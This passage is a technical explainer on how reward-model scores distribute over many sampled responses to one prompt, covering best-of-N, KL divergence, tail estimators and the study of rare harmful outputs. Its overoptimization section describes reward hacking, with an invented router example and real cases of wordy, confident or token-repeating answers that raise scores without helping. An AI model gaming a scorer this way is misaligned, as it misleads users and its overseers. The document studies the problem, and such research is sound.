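# What the Distribution of Reward Scores over Sampled Responses Reveals about a Language Model

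## Background: scoring many responses to one prompt

A language model can give many different responses to the same prompt. A second model, called a reward model, takes the prompt and a response and outputs a score meant to reflect the response's quality. If we sample a few hundred or a few thousand responses to one prompt and score them all, the scores form a distribution with a centre, a spread, two tails and sometimes several peaks. Some conclusions about the language model follow from these scores alone, while others require independent knowledge of how good the responses are, and the two are easy to confuse.

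Responses to the same prompt vary because a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the software picks each token at random. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and the software draws one according to those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole response, so for any prompt the model defines a distribution over all possible responses. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities at each step. Near 0, the software almost always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it uses the model's own probabilities unchanged. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as a common range for generating many candidates to choose from. Even if the most likely token had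 a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the response made up only of those tokens would appear about once in 38,000 samples.

The base model is the model that generates the responses, before any selection by score or further training on the scores. A pool is the set of scored responses to one prompt, and m is the number of responses in it.

### How a reward model learns to score

Most reward models learn from comparisons. A person, or a stronger model standing in for a person, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then looks for scores that predict these choices under the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

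P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Developers usually build the scorer from a language model by adding a small layer that turns the model's final internal state into a single number. They then adjust the weights to minimize the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to each recorded choice. A pair adds 0.13 to this loss if the scorer orders it correctly by two points and 2.13 if it orders it wrongly by the same margin, so the weights change mostly in response to wrongly ordered pairs.

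The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding five points to every score changes no prediction. The added constant could even differ between prompts without affecting the loss, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. A score of 3 therefore means little by itself, and a response that scores 3 on one prompt may be worse than a response that scores 1 on another. Some scorers use a different scale, such as outcome reward models, which learn from answers labelled right or wrong and output a probability of correctness, so their scores cannot exceed 1.

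### Why the score is only a proxy

The score is an imperfect proxy for true quality, which is whether the answer is correct, helpful or safe. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) name too little data and the biases of the people who supply it as reasons for the gap. Noise in the comparisons is another. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) replaced human annotators with a 70-billion-parameter reward model and drew 300,000 choices at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Of these choices, 33.6% went against the model's own ranking. The noise was artificial, but it gives an idea of how often the worse of two close responses wins under the formula.

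Some errors would remain even with more data. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) points out that a single score per response cannot capture cyclic preferences. If most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can reproduce all three preferences. A reward model that fit the annotators' choices perfectly would still reproduce only what they prefer in a controlled setting, which may differ from what users need.

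To measure the gap between reward scores and true quality, researchers need another way to assess quality. In mathematics and programming, an automatic checker can compare the answer with a known solution or run the code. Elsewhere, researchers rely on a trusted judge or on a "gold" reward model, a stronger scorer whose scores they treat as correct for the experiment. A gold model makes large experiments cheap, but it is also a learned model with its own errors, so these experiments measure how one scorer differs from another and only indirectly how a scorer differs from human judgment.

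### The distribution of scores for one prompt

Suppose a pool of ten responses has the scores −1.2, −0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8, 1.1, 1.5, 1.9 and 3.4. A histogram groups the scores into intervals and shows how many fall into each. Quantiles mark positions in the sorted list. The median, or 50% quantile, lies between 0.6 and 0.8. The score rank u of a response is the fraction of responses to the same prompt that score lower, so the response that scored 1.9 has a rank of 0.8.

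The survival function gives the chance that a response scores above a level t:

P(S > t) = 1 − F(t),

where S is the score of a randomly sampled response and F(t) is the chance of a score of t or less. The name comes from the study of lifetimes, where the same function gives the chance of surviving past time t. In the pool of ten, the estimated chance of exceeding 1 is 4/10 and the chance of exceeding 2 is 1/10. For t = 4 the estimate is zero, but ten samples cannot distinguish an impossible event from one that happens once in a hundred tries. The survival function is the natural way to look at the upper end of the scores, where a histogram has only a few scattered bars.

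### Best-of-N

The simplest way to use the scores is best-of-N sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of N sampled responses. It does not change the language model's weights.

If no two responses tie, the rank of a random response is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner's rank is below u only if all N responses rank below u, which happens with probability u^N. The winner's rank therefore has density N·u^(N−1) and average N/(N+1), or roughly 1 − 1/N. The average is 0.8 for best-of-4 and 0.985 for best-of-64. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) note in *Whether or Where?* that at N = 64, about half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of the distribution.

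Picking the highest-scoring of N responses depends only on the order of the scores. Replacing every score with its exponential greatly changes the shape of the histogram, but the same response is still picked. The true quality of that response depends on the quality of responses near the 1 − 1/N quantile of the scores, and a scorer can be accurate over most of its range but poor in that narrow region.

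Selection makes some responses more common than they were under the base model. The usual measure of this change is the KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a new distribution P and the base model's distribution Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log(P(y) / Q(y)),

with the sum running over all responses y. The value is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows when P favours responses that Q rarely produces. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. People often speak of a KL "distance", although swapping P and Q generally changes the result.

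For best-of-N, the KL divergence from the base model is log N − (N − 1)/N for any model, prompt or scorer, again provided that scores do not tie. This is the average, over the selected responses, of the logarithm of N·u^(N−1), the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of a response at rank u. The divergence is 0.64 nats for best-of-4, 3.17 for best-of-64 and 8.01 for best-of-8,192. Training a model to raise its score also moves it away from the base model, often much further than best-of-N does, and developers commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the score to limit this shift.

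### Light and heavy tails

Two distributions can look alike near the centre but differ greatly in their tails. A tail is light if the chance of exceeding t falls at least exponentially fast as t grows, and heavy if it falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues use the standard formal definition, under which a distribution is heavy-tailed if e^(λt) · P(S > t) grows without limit for every λ > 0. The exponential distribution is the borderline case and counts as light.

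| Tail | Example | Chance of exceeding t | t = 2 | t = 5 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Standard normal | about e^(−t²/2) / (t·√(2π)) for large t | 0.023 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| Exponential | Exponential with rate 1 | e^(−t) | 0.14 | 0.007 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Heavy | Pareto with exponent 2 and minimum 1 | 1/t² | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The chances of exceeding two units under the three distributions are within a factor of about eleven of each other. A draw exceeds ten units one time in 100 under the Pareto distribution, one time in about 22,000 under the exponential, and practically never under the normal. Raising the level from 10 to 20 units divides the exponential chance by another 22,000 but the Pareto chance by only four. Because the chance of large values falls so slowly in a heavy-tailed distribution, one extreme value can dominate a sample.

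A reward model with a limited input length can receive only finitely many different texts, so its scores have a maximum and cannot, strictly speaking, be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a tail heavy in effect if the scores reach large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well over the range they cover. Whether this holds for a particular pool of responses is an estimation problem with its own statistical methods.

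Papers also use "heavy tail" to mean different things. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) rescales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and calls a tail heavy when many responses score close to the maximum. A result about one kind of heavy tail may not hold for another.

### Overoptimization

In an invented example, a company samples answers to the question of how to reset a router and scores them with a reward model trained on the judgments of annotators who tended to prefer longer answers. A technician also grades the answers out of ten. The technician gives a random answer a 6. The answer with the highest reward score out of four is usually clear and complete, and the technician gives it an 8. The top answer out of a thousand has by far the highest reward score, but the technician gives it a 4 because it runs to three pages, repeats itself and describes a menu that the router does not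 have.

Overoptimization, or reward hacking, is a fall in true quality caused by pushing the score higher. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. The thousandth sample in the example did raise the score, but the score no longer tracked the technician's grade. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists similar real cases, including wordy, confident answers that help no one and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

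*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this effect by plotting the gold model's score against KL divergence, both for best-of-N and for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for high scores). The gold score rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare the effect in best-of-N to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes selection as a competition between the upper score tails of correct and incorrect responses, in which an incorrect response can score highest.

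### What people use the distribution for

The most direct use of the scores is to choose among the sampled responses. Someone running best-of-N has to decide how many responses to sample, and the pool of scored responses shows how fast the top score rises as N grows.

A second use is judging how dangerous it is to optimize the score, whether by selection or by training. The danger depends partly on the weight of the upper tail, which affects how much a model's score can rise for a small change in KL divergence.

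The distribution can also help to estimate how often harmful responses occur when they are rare. The scorer is then a judge, which is a model or rule that rates how harmful a response is. The survival function at the judge's threshold gives the chance that one sampled response to the prompt is harmful. If that chance is one in 100,000, a pool of 1,000 responses will contain no harmful ones 99% of the time, so counting them is not enough and any estimate has to extrapolate from the milder responses in the pool.

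In all of these, the histogram does not show which response received which score. Shuffling a pool's scores at random among its responses would leave the histogram, the quantiles and the survival function unchanged, but a high score would then be unrelated to quality or harm. So the shape of the distribution cannot show that the top scores deserve trust, unless one adds an assumption about how scores relate to quality or checks some of the responses.

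### Model, prompt and scorer

A score distribution depends on the model that wrote the responses, the prompt, and the scorer. Any of the three can produce a long tail or a second peak, so neither feature necessarily comes from the language model.

The prompt alone visibly changes the shape of the score distribution. Aouad and colleagues sampled 8,192 responses to each of four prompts from one model and scored them all with the same gold reward model. None of the four distributions was quite normal. All had a longer tail on the low-scoring side, but their skewness (a measure of asymmetry that is zero for a normal distribution) ranged from −0.22 to −0.75, the latter for a creative-writing prompt.

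Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 texts from the chat model Llama 7B-chat. Scores for the random strings were skewed slightly to the right, with a tail heavier than a normal distribution's, but one outlier made it uncertain whether the distribution was heavy-tailed. Scores for the Llama texts were roughly normal and skewed to the left. The random strings were also much longer, so length may explain part of the difference.

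Even the format of the scorer's input can affect the scores. Gui and colleagues took 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and scored them with the same reward model, once with the question included and once without. With the question, best-of-N was most accurate at N = 64. Without it, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by six percentage points at N = 256. Before attributing a feature of the scores to the language model, one should therefore rescore the same responses with a second scorer and then try other prompts.

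## Collecting the scores and plotting them

A histogram of scores also depends on the settings used to collect them. A length limit can add a cluster of low scores by cutting responses off, and a scorer that rounds its output creates ties. The settings should therefore be recorded with the scores.

### Prompts and sampling settings

The first step is to choose the prompts, ideally before looking at any scores. Someone who picks the four strangest histograms out of hundreds learns little about ordinary prompts. Aouad and colleagues chose the four prompts for their published histograms by topic and question ID, without inspecting the rewards. Their full test set had 128 prompts, about a third of them on coding. None of the 128 appeared in the training data of their proxy reward models.

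The next choice is the sampling temperature. A token that is 100 times less likely than the most likely token at temperature 1 is 10,000 times less likely at temperature 0.5. Lower temperatures therefore produce more duplicates and fewer unusual responses, good or bad.

Many systems also limit which tokens can be sampled. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p, and discards the rest. The losses compound over a response, so if top-p removes 2% of the probability at each step, only 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, of the 100-token responses that the model would otherwise write can still occur. The missing responses all contain at least one unlikely token. Some are garbled, but others are unusually good or harmful, and drawing more samples will not recover them. A study of the model's own tails should use the settings of Aouad and colleagues, which are temperature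 1, top-p 1 and no top-k limit (a cap on the number of candidate tokens), while a study of a deployed product should use the product's settings.

Aouad and colleagues also capped responses at 1,024 tokens. A response that reaches the cap stops in mid-sentence, often before its answer, and tends to get a low score that reflects the cap more than the model. Deleting these responses would bias the pool towards short answers. It is better to raise the cap, or to record which responses reached it and plot them in a separate colour. Scorers have length limits too. In *Poolwise*, a study of reward models that select responses across many prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) cut inputs off at 4,096 tokens from the right, which removes the end of a very long response.

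### How many responses to sample

In a pool of 1,024 responses, about ten will score above a level that each response has a 1% chance of exceeding. That count varies by about three from pool to pool, so an estimate of the chance from one pool is uncertain by roughly 30%. A pool of this size gives almost no information about events rarer than one in 1,000.

| Pool size m | Expected responses in the top 1% | Expected responses in the top 0.1% | Chance of missing a 1-in-1,000 event | Highest rate compatible with seeing none (95% confidence) |
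|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 97% | 8.9% |
| 120 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 89% | 2.5% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 1 | 36% | 0.29% |
| 8,192 | 82 | 8 | 0.03% | 0.037% |

The number of responses sampled per prompt varies widely in published work. *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a method for deciding when to stop sampling, drew at most 32 per prompt in its main experiments. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025), a method for dividing a sampling budget among prompts, averaged 120. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* used an existing dataset with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model.

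Resampling the pool with replacement (the bootstrap) helps show how uncertain an average is, but it never produces a score above the highest one in the pool. Extending the range requires more responses or an assumption about the shape of the tail. With 128 prompts and 8,192 responses each, Aouad and colleagues had just over a million responses to score. Dividing the same total among 1,024 prompts, with 1,024 responses each, would give better estimates of averages over prompts but worse estimates of tails.

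### Duplicates, ties and the scorer's input

Short answers often repeat word for word, and an estimate of the score distribution should include these duplicates. If 40% of the responses are the single word "Canberra", they should make up 40% of the histogram. The number of distinct texts is also worth reporting, because ten copies of one text at the top of a pool are only one example of a high-scoring response. For training data, however, Aouad and colleagues excluded pairs of identical responses, since such a pair contains no preference to learn.

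Different responses can also tie. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked two closed models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, to rate each response with a digit, and averaged ten ratings per response. Even after averaging, 27% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt tied for one model and 36% for the other. Reward models can produce ties through rounding. In the 16-bit format bf16, numbers between 8 and 16 come in steps of 1/16, so a pool of a thousand scores in that range will contain many equal values. Ties make score rank and the best-of-N formulas ambiguous. Researchers usually break ties at random or by another rule that ignores quality labels.

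When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored responses with three reward models in 32-bit precision on another type of GPU, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.9996 or higher. Rounding therefore hardly affects the overall shape of the distribution. It can still change the order of the top few responses, which would barely lower the correlation over the whole dataset.

A reward model should receive every response in the chat template it was trained with, which is the set of markers that separates the user's message from the response. A good check is to reproduce a published benchmark result before scoring anything new. In twelve such comparisons, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski came within one percentage point of the published figures.

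A study should record failed requests separately. Out of 55,536 requests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused 70, and another 233 outputs reached the token limit. These numbers are small, but if a judge refuses to rate the most harmful responses, dropping its refusals removes part of the tail that a safety study is meant to measure.

### Why prompts stay separate

Adding a constant to every score for one prompt does not change how that prompt's responses compare with each other, but it does change a histogram that combines scores from several prompts.

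Suppose prompt A asks for the capital of Australia and prompt B for a poem about rain, and we sample 1,000 responses to each. Both sets of scores are normal with standard deviation 1, but the mean is 1 for A and 7 for B. The combined histogram has two peaks because the prompts have different means, so the peaks aren't evidence that the model writes two kinds of response to either prompt. Subtracting 6 from every score for B merges the peaks without changing any response or which response to each prompt scores highest. If we instead sample 990 responses to A and 10 to B, ten ordinary poems appear as outliers, about six standard deviations above the mean for A.

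Subtracting each prompt's mean removes the false peaks but not every false tail. Suppose two prompts have normal scores with the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 3. Excess kurtosis, a measure of tail weight that is zero for a normal distribution, is zero for each prompt but 1.9 for the two combined. Plotting each prompt separately and then summarizing the results across prompts, for example by the median skewness, is therefore safer.

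Reward scores differ greatly between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated the share of score variance that lies between prompts rather than within them. On HelpSteer2, a set of responses with human ratings, the share was 34% to 64% for six reward models and about zero for the human ratings. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) found that a prompt's average score for a given language model is predictable. One explanation it offers is that some responses, such as refusals, get low scores in training whatever the prompt, which gives the reward model a scale that is partly shared across prompts.

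This matters when selecting responses across prompts, for instance to build a training set. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took 378 prompts from the older HelpSteer dataset, each with four responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% of all responses with the highest reward scores. These had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, depending on the reward model, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. The researchers then subtracted each prompt's mean score, estimated from twelve separately generated responses, and selected the top 30% again. The subtraction kept the order within each prompt the same, but the average rating of the selection fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six reward models. In the worst case, half of the selection changed, and the new responses had an average rating of 2.65, compared with 3.31 for those they replaced.

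On HelpSteer, the prompt-level part of the score carried information about quality. Human ratings there also differ between prompts, with a between-prompt share of 26%. On HelpSteer2, human ratings hardly differ between prompts, but the reward scores still do. Only outside ratings can show whether differences in reward scores between prompts reflect differences in quality. Accuracy within prompts can't show this. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model to match each prompt's average rating as well as the differences within it, the model's selection improved by 0.12 points, although its accuracy within prompts fell slightly, from 76.1% to 75.3%.

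Fixed cut-offs also transfer poorly between datasets. For five of the six models, a cut-off set to keep 30% of responses on one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26% to 35% on the other half, but 46% to 60% on HelpSteer2. Raw scores from different reward models are even harder to combine. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) scored single tokens as answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and found large differences in scale and range between reward models.

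### Reading the plots

A histogram is the best first plot for seeing the centre, the spread and any peaks in the scores. Short bars are noisy, so a bar that should hold ten responses will often hold seven or thirteen. If a peak disappears when the bars become slightly wider, it was probably noise.

A kernel density estimate smooths the histogram by replacing each score with a small bell curve and adding the curves up. Raman and colleagues set the width of the curves to the standard deviation times m^(−1/5), which is a quarter of the standard deviation for m = 1,024. Kernel density estimation worked better for their purpose than fitting a normal or skewed normal distribution. The estimate can't be used to judge the far tail, because above the highest score it only follows the edge of the last bell curve.

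A normal Q–Q (quantile–quantile) plot compares the sorted scores with the values that a normal distribution would produce. Aouad and colleagues subtract the pool's mean from each score and divide by its standard deviation. They then plot the i-th smallest result against

q_i = Φ⁻¹((i − 1/2)/m),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching quantile of the standard normal distribution. Normal scores lie close to the diagonal. In the earlier pool of ten scores, the mean is 0.81 and the standard deviation 1.22, so the top score of 3.4 becomes 2.13. The normal value for the largest of ten is 1.64, and the point lies above the diagonal. That looks like a heavy upper tail, but the largest of ten normal draws has a standard deviation of about 0.6, so a gap of 0.5 is unremarkable. Plotting a few simulated normal pools of the same size next to the real one makes such judgments easier.

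A log-survival plot shows the logarithm of the fraction of responses that score above t. An exponential tail gives a straight line, because each extra unit of score divides the fraction by the same factor. A normal tail bends downwards. With logarithms to base 10, the standard normal curve falls by an average of 1.6 per unit between t = 2 and t = 5, and by 3.3 per unit between 5 and 10. The curve for a Pareto distribution with exponent 2 flattens, falling by 0.27 and 0.12 per unit over the same ranges. The last few points on the right each represent only a handful of responses, so a bend that depends on them may not appear in another pool.

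| Feature of the scores | Normal Q–Q plot | Log-survival plot |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | Points follow the diagonal | Curve gets steadily steeper |
| Heavy upper tail | Right end rises above the diagonal | Curve flattens to the right |
| A few low outliers | Left end drops below the diagonal | Little visible change |
| Two separate peaks | Steep stretch between two flatter ones | Plateau between two drops |
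| Many ties | Horizontal steps | Vertical steps |

### What real pools look like

The skew towards low scores in the four pools of Aouad and colleagues is too large to be due to chance. In a normal pool of 8,192 scores, skewness varies by only about 0.03 by chance, and the skew in even the least skewed of the four was more than seven times as large. The creative-writing pool also had an excess kurtosis of 1.19, so extreme scores were more common than in a normal distribution. On the Q–Q plots, the departures from normality were most visible in the tails. The scaling law in the same paper assumes normal scores but still fitted the results well, so a normal approximation can be good enough for averages over many prompts even when it describes single prompts poorly.

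Wan and colleagues describe the score distribution for a typical prompt in their data as roughly bell-shaped. Occasionally, a prompt had mostly high scores and a few very low ones. The low scores inflate the standard deviation and make the best responses look less exceptional than they are, so Wan and colleagues' stopping rule discounts extreme low scores. A pool of 32 responses is too small to show much more about the shape, because skewness varies by about 0.4 by chance at that size.

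Across twelve combinations of language model and reward model, Raman and colleagues found mostly smooth distributions with a few peaks and sometimes a skew. When the reward model ArmoRM scored responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the vast majority of the distributions were skewed to the left. They used this skew to explain why their method did worse with ArmoRM than with two other reward models scoring the same language model, which suggests that the skew came at least partly from ArmoRM.

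Reward scores for responses to mathematics problems tend to have two peaks. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) sampled 1,024 responses to each of several grade-school problems and consistently found two overlapping bell curves under three reward models. It suggests that Bradley–Terry training pushes responses into a preferred and a rejected cluster. The peaks could also correspond to correct and incorrect answers, and the histogram alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

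*Sample, Don't Search* and Wan and colleagues both appeal to the central limit theorem to explain the bell shapes. Under this theorem, a sum of many small, independent contributions is approximately normal. But the parts of a neural network depend strongly on each other, so the theorem gives little reason to expect normal scores.

The highest scores in a pool may follow a simpler distribution than the pool as a whole. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026), the bulk of each of nine distributions from a small Llama model on competition mathematics was skewed and had several peaks, but a normal curve fitted the top 20% of each. The evidence includes nearly perfect R² values on Q–Q plots, which are a weak test because both axes contain sorted numbers and almost any two sorted lists correlate strongly. A curve that fits the top 20% well may also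 fit the top 0.1% poorly.

### Does post-training narrow the spread?

There is good evidence that post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, makes responses to the same prompt more alike. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) had the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B each answer 200 questions ten times, and grouped responses with similar wording. The average number of groups per question fell from 9.26 in the pretrained version to 3.58 in the instruction-tuned one, and the share of questions with only one group rose from 1% to 28.5%. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) also found that responses became more alike on average over 15 tasks, while quality rose. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that the entropy of responses, a measure of their randomness, declined continuously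 during training.

These are measurements of text, and the spread of scores can differ from them. Ten differently worded answers may all get about the same score, and two groups of near-identical answers may get very different scores if one group is wrong.

*GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) studies GRPO, a training method that compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt. On grade-school mathematics, the coefficient of variation of the rewards (the standard deviation divided by the mean) fell sharply during roughly the first 500 steps, then levelled off above zero. But this ratio also falls when the mean rises. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, improving from 50% to 80% correct halves the ratio from 1 to 0.5, while the standard deviation only falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

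Wan and colleagues trained a model in seven rounds on pairs of better and worse responses, and their stopping rule needed fewer samples per prompt as training went on. This is indirect evidence that scores may vary less as training proceeds, because the rule stops early when scores vary little but also when one response already scores far above the average.

One could test directly whether post-training changes the spread of scores by sampling the model before and after post-training on the same prompts with the same settings, scoring both sets of responses with the same reward model, and comparing the standard deviations for each prompt. A constant added to every score for a prompt would not affect this comparison. If the spread were narrower after post-training, best-of-N sampling would raise the score by less.

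## Measuring how heavy the upper tail is

On a log-survival plot, a heavy tail flattens to the right and a normal tail bends downwards, but this curvature often depends on a handful of responses. Extreme value theory is the statistics of maxima and of values beyond high thresholds. It describes the tail with a single number, the shape parameter ξ, and provides a way to calculate how uncertain an estimate of ξ is.

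### Three laws for the highest score

Suppose we sample N responses, record the highest score, and repeat this many times. The distribution of these highest scores shifts to the right as N grows. To compare different values of N, we subtract a typical value b_N from each highest score and divide by a typical spread a_N. If the distribution of the rescaled scores converges to a fixed distribution as N grows, then by the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem the limit must be one of three types: Fréchet, Gumbel or Weibull. The sign of ξ determines which.

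| Shape ξ | Law for the maximum | Example | Level that 1 draw in 100 exceeds | Level that 1 draw in 10,000 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Fréchet | Pareto with exponent 2 (ξ = 0.5) | 10 | 100 |
| Zero | Gumbel | Exponential with rate 1 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| Zero | Gumbel | Standard normal | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Negative | Weibull | Uniform between 0 and 1 (ξ = −1) | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

A positive ξ means the tail is heavy and falls like a power of the score, with exponent 1/ξ. A negative ξ means the scores have a ceiling. A ξ of zero usually goes with a light tail, but there are exceptions. The lognormal distribution, which is the exponential of a normal variable, is heavy-tailed by the standard definition but has ξ = 0.

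The three laws are limits for large N, and convergence is slow for normal scores. In *Sample, Don't Search*, the Gumbel law closely matched the distribution of the highest reward once N reached about 32. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* reports an average error of 3–4% for the approximation with normal scores at that sample size.

A pool has only one highest score, so estimating ξ from maxima would waste most of the data. Fortunately, the same ξ also describes how far scores exceed a high threshold t. For a wide class of distributions, these excesses approach a generalized Pareto distribution:

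P(S − t > y, given S > t) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ is a scale in score points. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), the exponential distribution. With σ = 1, the chance that a response above the threshold exceeds it by more than five points is 8% for ξ = 0.5 and 0.7% for ξ = 0. For ξ = −0.5 it is zero, because no excess can then be larger than σ/|ξ|, or two points.

### The slope of the log-survival plot

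The simplest estimator treats the tail above t as exponential and measures how steeply the log-survival plot falls. If k responses score above t, the estimated rate is

λ = k / Σ(s_i − t),

or one divided by the average excess. With natural logarithms, the plot falls by λ per point of score. The standard error is about λ/√k. It is tempting to fit a line through the plotted points by least squares instead, but each point counts all the responses to its right, so neighbouring points are not independent and the usual regression formula understates the uncertainty.

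One slope is not enough to determine the shape of the tail, because almost any curve looks straight over a short range. Measuring the slope again at a higher threshold shows whether it changes. For a standard normal distribution, the rate rises from 2.1 in the top 10% to 2.9 in the top 1%, while for a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, it falls from 0.32 to 0.10. In a pool of 1,000 normal scores, the top 1% contains only ten responses, so the second rate would have a standard error of 0.9, too large to show that the curve had steepened. A pool of 10,000 would reduce the standard error to 0.3.

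### The Hill estimator

The Hill estimator, which Bruce Hill published in 1975, is the standard tool for tails that follow a power law. Sort the scores from highest to lowest as s_1, s_2 and so on, and choose a number k of top scores. The estimate is

H = (1/k) · Σ log(s_i / s_(k+1)),

with the sum running over the top k scores. It works because the logarithm of a Pareto variable is exponential with mean ξ, so averaging the excesses on a logarithmic scale recovers ξ. The standard error is about H/√k.

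Suppose the eight highest scores in a pool are 9.0, 7.2, 6.4, 5.8, 5.2, 4.8, 4.4 and 4.0. We set k = 7, which makes 4.0 the threshold.

| Score | log(score / 4.0) | The same after adding 10 to every score | The same after subtracting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 1.79 |
| 7.2 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 1.44 |
| 6.4 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 1.22 |
| 5.8 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 1.03 |
| 5.2 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.79 |
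| 4.8 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| 4.4 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Average (H) | 0.40 | 0.14 | 1.03 |

The Hill estimate for the original scores is 0.40 with a standard error of 0.15, which corresponds to a Pareto tail with exponent 2.5. Adding ten points to every score lowers the estimate to 0.14, while subtracting three raises it to 1.03, which implies a tail with an infinite mean. Subtracting five would make the threshold negative and its logarithm undefined. Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine the constant added to the scores, so a Hill estimate computed from raw reward scores is partly arbitrary.

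The estimator also assumes a heavy tail. Every term in the sum is positive or zero, so H cannot be negative, and the estimator fits a power law to any pool whose top scores are positive. For a standard normal distribution, which has a light tail, H is still about 0.21 over the top 5% and 0.13 over the top 1%.

A small k gives a noisy estimate, while a large k includes scores from the centre of the distribution, where no power law holds. Hsu and colleagues suggest setting k to the square root of the pool size, or to 5–10% of the pool. A common check is a Hill plot, which shows H for every k. A flat stretch supports a power law, and a steady drift suggests there is none.

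### Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution

A generalized Pareto fit estimates ξ and σ together from the excesses over t. It is a better default for reward scores than the Hill estimator because it allows ξ to be positive, zero or negative, and because adding a constant to all scores shifts t by the same amount, so the excesses don't change.

Software usually finds the values of ξ and σ that make the observed excesses most probable. A simpler method matches their average e and variance v:

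ξ = ½ · (1 − e²/v).

In the example, the seven excesses over 4.0 have a mean of 2.11 and a variance of 2.53, which gives ξ = −0.38, whereas the Hill estimate from the same scores was +0.40. The standard error of the new estimate is about 0.4, so seven excesses are too few to tell whether the tail is heavy, light or capped. The Hill estimate's small standard error is valid only if the tail follows a power law.

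The maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k when ξ is above −0.5. A pool of 1,024 responses has 51 in its top 5%, so the standard error is about 0.14 for a tail with ξ near zero. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ between two tails with 80% power takes at least 1,570 excesses from each, or about 31,400 responses per tail with a threshold at the top 5%. By the same formula, detecting a difference of 0.1 between one tail's ξ and a fixed value of zero takes half as many responses, about 15,700.

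Zhou also gives an example of a false alarm. The toxicity classifier Detoxify scored one completion for each of 2,000 prompts, so the data describe the tail across prompts, not for a single prompt. Adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the input appeared to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. Each estimate used 100 excesses, and a goodness-of-fit test rejected neither fit. With 30,000 prompts, the two estimates were nearly equal, at 0.907 and 0.916.

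The threshold must be high enough for the generalized Pareto formula to apply, but low enough to leave sufficient excesses for the fit. Researchers usually refit at several thresholds and check whether ξ stays roughly constant. Zhou required at least 500 excesses, a passed goodness-of-fit test, and a change in ξ of less than 0.05 when the threshold moved two percentage points in either direction.

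A stable estimate slightly below zero does not prove that the scores have a ceiling. For a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, matching the average and variance of the excesses gives ξ = −0.13 for the top 5% and −0.09 for the top 1%. The estimate approaches zero only slowly as the threshold rises.

### Rescaling the scores changes the tail

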